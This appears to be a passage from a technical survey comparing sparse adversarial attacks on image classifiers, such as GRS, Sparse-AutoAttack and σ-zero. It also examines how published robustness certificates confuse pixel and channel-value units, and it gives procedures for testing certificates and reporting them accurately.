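*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* replaces the three runs with one, called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). GRS swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to help choose which pixels to add and remove, and to set the new colours. It keeps a swap only if the network's output moves towards a mistake, so a misleading gradient can slow the search but can't push it to a worse image. When the search accepted every swap instead, accuracy under attack was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

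GRS uses about 30,000 forward passes per image. The paper compares it with Sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. GRS was significantly stronger in 8, significantly weaker in 1 and about as strong in the other 9. On CIFAR-10, GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, while running all three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack on every image took 527 to 699 seconds.

These are six of the 18 settings, with the accuracy left by each attack:

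| Network | Pixels | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both pooled | σ-zero | PGD₀ | GreedyPixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against small changes to every value (Gowal) | 20 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 23.3% | 23.7% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against changes of limited Euclidean length (Sehwag) | 20 | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 26.9% | 15.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% | 83.3% |
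| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% | 48.2% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, robust ResNet-50 (Wong) | 50 | 7.6% | 6.7% | 6.1% | 6.9% | 29.7% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% | 37.2% | 55.1% | 58.6% |

Pooling GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack lowers the accuracy in every row, by as much as 5 points compared with Sparse-AutoAttack alone.

### How the comparison handles other attacks

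The attacks in the last three columns of the table are not all tested on equal terms. PGD₀ already has a pixel budget, so the paper runs PGD₀'s original code. GreedyPixel sets pixels one at a time in a fixed order, and the paper stops it after the first k. For all the attacks, the paper rechecks that each success has a wrong label, at most k changed pixels and only values between 0 and 1.

The paper runs σ-zero without adapting it to pixels, so the attack still tries to change as few channel values as possible. The paper counts a success if the returned image differs from the original in at most k pixels. With a limit of 20 pixels, an image with 60 changed values in 20 pixels would be a success, while one with 21 changed values in 21 pixels would be a failure.

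σ-zero has no reason to prefer the second image. It replaces the channel count with a smooth formula, in which a change of δ to one value counts as

δ² / (δ² + 0.001).

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The program adds up these amounts over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all three colours of one pixel by 0.5 therefore adds as much to the total as changing one colour by 0.5 in each of three pixels.

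The σ-zero attack is very strong when the budget counts channels. *σ-zero* compares it with PGD₀, Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD at fixed channel budgets, with every attack set to change input values independently. The σ-zero attack gets the best results in 17 of 18 configurations. It is weaker than Sparse-AutoAttack under the 20-pixel budget in the GRS tests, where it leaves nine robust CIFAR-10 networks with 18.8% to 37.1% accuracy and Sparse-AutoAttack leaves them with 4.7% to 13.7%. The two papers use different networks and numbers of steps, so the difference in units may not explain the whole reversal.

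The mismatch matters less on ImageNet. In the *σ-zero* tests on four ImageNet networks, the median attack needed between 3 and 23 channel values, which always fit within 50 pixels. This may be why σ-zero did slightly better than Sparse-AutoAttack on the Wong network in the table.

A pixel version of σ-zero could replace δ² in the formula with the sum of the squared changes to a pixel's three colour values, so that a repainted pixel counts about once. It would also have to remove small changes a whole pixel at a time. This would be a new attack, so the published results for σ-zero would not show how well it works.

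### The attack that FocusBranch left out

Deng and colleagues left σ-zero out of their CIFAR-10 test of FocusBranch because of the same mismatch. On the greyscale datasets, they had used σ-zero to find images that could be attacked successfully within the budget, so that the verifier could skip them.

They could still have used some of σ-zero's results. If σ-zero had succeeded on an image by altering at most three pixels, they could validly have skipped that image at a budget of three. A failure would not have made the image a better candidate, but this is also true for greyscale images, where pixel and channel counts match.

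But a mismatched attack used on its own could leave more breakable images among the candidates. The verifier would waste time on them and verify a smaller share of the candidates.

### Attacking a classifier that votes

A certificate from random hiding or random noise covers the smoothed classifier, so an attack on the base classifier doesn't test the certificate. A changed image may fool the base classifier on one random copy without changing the result of the vote over thousands of copies. Attacks that need a gradient are also awkward to use, because the vote doesn't have a useful one.

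Sparse-RS needs only scores, so it can use vote shares. But with 10,000 queries and 1,000 random copies per query, attacking a single image takes 10 million runs of the base classifier. A tester can use fewer copies during the search, but should confirm each success with a fresh, larger sample.

Croce and colleagues found that a stronger search of this kind can show a defence to be less robust than it had appeared. They attacked two MNIST classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, which makes their gradients impractical to compute. With a budget of 12 pixels, an earlier attack had reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 69% and 77%. Sparse-RS reduced it to 45% and 49% on 100 test images.

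The number of queries can matter as much as the choice of attack. *σ-zero* tests Sparse-RS with 2,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist changes of limited l1 size, and reports an error of 30.9% when up to 24 channel values can change. Croce and colleagues allowed Sparse-RS 10,000 queries and reported 38.3% on what appears to be the same network. The σ-zero attack reached 38.7% in the first test, so the query limit may explain most of its lead over Sparse-RS there.

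### A test procedure

1. **Attack the same classifier.** Include the same preprocessing, and apply the changes at the point where the certificate counts them. For a smoothed classifier, attack the vote.
2. **Match the unit.** Run the attack on an RGB image with a budget of 1. A pixel attack may change up to three values at one position, while a channel attack may change only one value anywhere.
3. **Match the allowed values.** If the certificate assumes whole numbers from 0 to 255, round the attacked image and classify it again. Sparse-RS and GRS set changed values to the ends of the range, so rounding does not affect those values, but σ-zero can return values in between.
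4. **Use different kinds of search.** Run at least one attack that follows the gradient, if there is one, and one that doesn't, then pool their successes. Include the certified radius among the budgets, because a success there points to an error in the certificate or the test.
5. **Record both counts for every success.** Compare the final image with the original instead of relying on the attack's setting. An attack with a budget of 20 pixels may have changed fewer, since setting a black pixel to black changes nothing. Rescaling an image can also leave differences of about 0.00000001 in values that the attack never touched, and a simple count of non-zero differences would include them all.
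6. **Report the failures with their effort.** Give the attack, the unit, the budget and the number of steps or queries, because a failure means little without them.

The attack that gives the best limit in pixels may not give the best limit in channel values. Suppose three attacks succeed on the same image:

| Attack | Pixels changed | Channel values changed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
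| C | 4 | 7 |

Attack A shows that the true radius in pixels is at most 2, and attack B shows that the true radius in channel values is at most 4. Attack C lowers neither limit, but it is the only one of the three that fits a joint budget of 4 pixels and 7 channel values.

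## Checking and comparing published certificates

Two certificates with the same number can cover very different attacks, depending on whether the number counts pixels or channels. Papers do not always state the unit beside the number, but a reader can usually work it out from the definitions and formulas, without running the classifier.

### Finding the unit

1. **Read the definition of the l0 distance.** Levine and Feizi define it as the number of pixels at which two images differ, however many channels differ at each. The word "pixel" is not enough on its own, because later in the same paper they use it for single channel values when they discuss another method.
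2. **Find the number of units, d, in the formula.** For a 224 × 224 RGB image, 50,176 means pixels and 150,528 means channel values. Levine and Feizi give d as 224 × 224 for ImageNet. Lee and colleagues write the space of images with the exponent 224 × 224 × 3.
3. **Find what the mask or noise acts on.** One random choice per position gives a pixel certificate, and one per colour value gives a channel certificate.
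4. **Recalculate a published number** with each possible d.
5. **Read the code** if the text is still unclear, starting with the shape of the random mask.

For ablation, the recalculation in step 4 can use the largest possible radius. Suppose a paper reports that its CIFAR-10 copies keep 150 units and that it certifies the top label against 10 changes. The largest possible radius is 4 if the units are pixels (d = 1,024) and 13 if they are channel values (d = 3,072), so the 10 changes must be to channel values. A reported radius of 3 would be possible with either unit, so it would not show which one the paper used.

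For certificates based on random noise, the required vote share shows whether the budget counts pixels or channels. If each value stays unchanged with probability 0.1, certifying one change takes a share above 0.5965 when the noise acts on single channel values and above 0.6000 when it acts on whole colours. Lee and colleagues have released their ImageNet thresholds, so a reader can look up the required share. But in their README, they mark the ImageNet experiment "Not carefully checked" and ask readers to report problems.

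### 16 pixels against 1

The best-known comparison of sparse certificates is in Levine and Feizi's abstract, which gives median certificates of "16 pixels versus 1 pixel on ImageNet" for their method and that of Lee and colleagues. The two numbers have different units. According to a table caption in the paper, the 1 covers only one channel of one pixel, while the 16 covers all channels of 16 pixels. The abstract of the published AAAI version has the same wording.

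| Median certified radius | Hiding pixels (Levine and Feizi) | Random noise (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, in channel values | at least 16 | 1 |
| ImageNet, in whole pixels | 16 | 0 |
| MNIST, in either unit | 8 | 4 |

The median is 0 because the best classifier of Lee and colleagues certifies only 33.8% of images against changes to three channel values, less than the half a median requires. The "at least 16" is converted from pixels.

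Certified accuracy at a fixed budget measures the gap between the methods better than a ratio of medians, which is undefined when the medians are 16 and 0. Jia and colleagues tested both methods on 500 ImageNet images and divided the noise method's radii by three to convert them to pixels. The first row below uses the noise result from Lee and colleagues' own paper.

| Attack budget on ImageNet | Hiding pixels | Random noise |
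|---|---|---|
| 1 channel value | at least 60.2% | 53.8% |
| 1 pixel | 60.2% | 33.8% |
| 2 pixels | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| 5 pixels | 58.6% | 7.0% |

Ablation's known lead over the noise method is about 6 percentage points against a change to one channel value, 26 points against one repainted pixel, and 52 points against five. On CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues found a wider gap for one pixel, with 70.4% for ablation and 18.8% for the noise method. They picked the best noise setting separately for each budget but kept a single setting for ablation, so the selection favoured the noise method.

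Accuracy on unaltered images does not explain the ImageNet gap. The ablation classifier with the 16-pixel median classifies 61.0% of them correctly, and the two noise classifiers with a median of 1 channel value classify 59.2% and 65.0% correctly.

### Both methods on channel values

Levine and Feizi also compared the two methods in the same units, treating an ImageNet image as 150,528 separate channel values for both. They looked at how much of the image each method can show the base classifier if both must certify robustness to one changed value from the same vote share.

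With noise that leaves each value unchanged with probability 0.1, the required share is 0.59647, which they print as .596. For ablation, a single altered value appears in a fraction e/150,528 of the copies, where e is the number of values kept. The certificate therefore needs

0.59647 − e/150,528 ≥ 0.5,

which allows e to be at most 14,521. Starting from the rounded .596 would give 14,450, so anyone repeating the calculation needs the extra digits. Levine and Feizi call the 14,521 values "pixels" in this passage and say they are 9.6% of the image. Dividing by the 50,176 actual pixels would give a misleading 28.9%.

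The noise method leaves slightly more values intact, 15,053 on average, but the classifier does not know which they are. To measure the cost, Levine and Feizi calculate the mutual information between a copy and the original image, which is the average number of bits that the copy reveals about the original. They assume that all images are equally likely. Each value kept by ablation then reveals 8 bits, because it has 256 equally likely levels, and 14,521 of them reveal 116,168 bits. For the noise method, with κ = 0.1 as the chance of keeping a value, each of the 150,528 values reveals

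log₂ 256 + κ log₂ κ + (1 − κ) log₂((1 − κ)/255) ≈ 0.336 bits,

or about 50,590 bits in total. If the noisy copies came with a list of the intact values, they would reveal about 120,000 bits. More than half of the information is lost because the list is missing.

Some of ablation's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the choice of unit, but the size of the advantage does. When the same calculation treats each pixel as one symbol with 16.8 million possible colours, ablation can keep 5,017 pixels, which reveal 120,408 bits, while the noise method reveals about 96,890. Ablation's lead shrinks from 130% to 24% because the classifier's uncertainty now has to cover 50,176 pixels instead of 150,528 channel values.

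The assumption that all images are equally likely is unrealistic for photographs, as Levine and Feizi acknowledge. In a patch of blue sky, a network can often detect a random value because it clashes with its neighbours, which recovers some of the missing list. The kept values also share some information, so the true totals are lower for both methods. The calculation compares the copies but can't predict how accurately a trained network would label them.

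### Three channels set "separately"

Jia and colleagues write that when they hide pixels in a colour image, "we set the values of the three channels of each pixel separately". This could mean that they give each channel of a hidden pixel its own fill value, such as the average red, green or blue value. It could also mean that they choose separately for each channel whether to hide it, which would give a channel certificate.

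The rest of the paper supports the first reading. Just before this sentence, the procedure keeps the values of e randomly chosen pixels and overwrites the rest. The image has d pixels, and the attack size in the theorem is the number of pixels the attacker perturbs. The radius formula uses these quantities. Jia and colleagues also divide Lee and colleagues' radii by three to convert them to pixels, and their result for one pixel, 33.8%, equals the one Lee and colleagues report for three channel values.

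Jia and colleagues trained their networks with Levine and Feizi's released code. Its "--keep" option sets the number of retained pixels. In the accompanying paper, a hidden colour pixel becomes six zeros, so all its channels disappear together. The README does not show the mask, but a reader can confirm its shape by running the masking function on one colour image and checking that the three channels are always hidden at the same positions.

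The formula and the documented settings give a pixel certificate, so the 69.2% top-3 result on ImageNet has a budget of five whole pixels.

A program that followed the second reading, with a separate random mask for each colour, but kept the pixel formula would issue false pixel certificates. With 1,000 of 50,176 positions kept, the formula allows radii of up to 34 pixels for the top label. With separate masks, a repainted pixel would have three chances to appear in a copy, so the true limit would be 11 pixels. The program's radii would still be valid as counts of channel values.

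### Settings, statistics and baselines

The MNIST comparison, 8 against 4, needs no conversion, but the two experiments were set up differently. Levine and Feizi tried 20 values for the number of pixels kept and chose the one with the best median on the test set, using accuracy to break a tie. Lee and colleagues chose their noise level by the average radius on separate validation images, calculated with the Gaussian certificate, which is looser than their own. Another noise level might have given them a median above 4. Lee and colleagues also used black-and-white digits, while Levine and Feizi used grey levels. Greyscale results, including those of Pal and colleagues for Box-NN, are weak evidence of how a method performs on colour images.

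Certificates being compared should also use the same confidence level and sample size. The ablation medians stayed the same when Levine and Feizi adopted the stricter settings of Lee and colleagues, so those settings do not explain the comparison above. The method of estimating the vote can matter more. For attacks that change one pixel of an ImageNet image, the better estimate that Jia and colleagues used raises ablation's certified accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, so a lead of that size in another paper could come entirely from the estimate.

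A certificate also needs to be compared with attacks on the same classifier. In their abstract, Levine and Feizi argue that their MNIST certificate is tight because its median of 8 pixels is close to the number that attacks need on unprotected classifiers. The attack they cite needs a median of 9 pixels on an ordinary network. But the certificate applies to a different classifier, so it and the attack do not bound the same radius. On Levine and Feizi's own classifier, the same attack needed a median of 31 pixels. They also counted an attack as successful if it made the classifier abstain, which does not contradict a certificate because the certificate covers only the ideal vote.

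### What a certificate leaves open

A correct radius in a clearly stated unit may still be weaker evidence of security than it seems. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates measure the distance to the nearest image with a different predicted label, whether or not the current label is right. An image that an attacker has already altered can therefore have a large certificate for its wrong label. Their extreme example is a useless classifier that always returns the same label and so certifies every image.

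Suppose a program labels an incoming picture "dog" and certifies that label for changes of up to 5 pixels. If an attacker had already changed at most 5 pixels, the program would also label the original "dog", because the original is within 5 pixels of the incoming picture. If the attacker had changed 20, the original may have been a cat picture that the program would label correctly. If the certificate covered 5 channel values instead of 5 pixels, then among attacks that change whole pixels, it would rule out only those on a single pixel.

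Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate scheme in use gives reliable information only when it fails to issue a certificate. That conclusion is too strong when there is a firm limit on what the attacker can reach, and they accept that the prediction stays constant under such a limit. Their warning applies fully when the limit is a guess.

Attackers can also make changes that sparse certificates don't cover. Brightening a whole ImageNet photograph by one level can alter all 50,176 pixels, and rotating it slightly can alter most of them. Both changes affect far more pixels than any sparse certificate covers, although a person may hardly notice them. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to rule out nearby images that are not worth trying, and they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

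They consider the objection that even a partial guarantee improves security. They answer that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections, and they call the result "security theater". They offer no experiment to test this prediction about how people behave, but it is still a good reason to state a certificate's limits next to its radius.

### Reporting a certified radius

A published radius should come with the following information:

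- the unit, and whether all channels of a changed pixel are free;
- the image size, the colour format and the stage of processing at which the changes count;
- the number of units kept or the noise level, and whether one classifier produced all the figures;
- accuracy on unaltered images, and the treatment of wrong answers and abstentions;
- the confidence level for each image and the number of random copies, or a statement that the certificate is deterministic;
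- the number of test images and how the authors selected them;
- the computing time and hardware, which Cullen and colleagues want authors to compare more often;
- any radius in the other unit, marked as converted or directly computed.

For the ImageNet result of Levine and Feizi, the main points fit in one sentence:

A ResNet-50 that receives 1,000 of the 50,176 pixels in each random copy of an image has an accuracy of 61.0% on 400 random ImageNet validation images (224 × 224, RGB). Its median certified radius is 16 pixels when the attacker may change all three channels of each pixel, which converts to a radius of at least 16 channel values. The median counts misclassified images as uncertified. Each image's certificate uses 10,000 copies and holds with 95% confidence.
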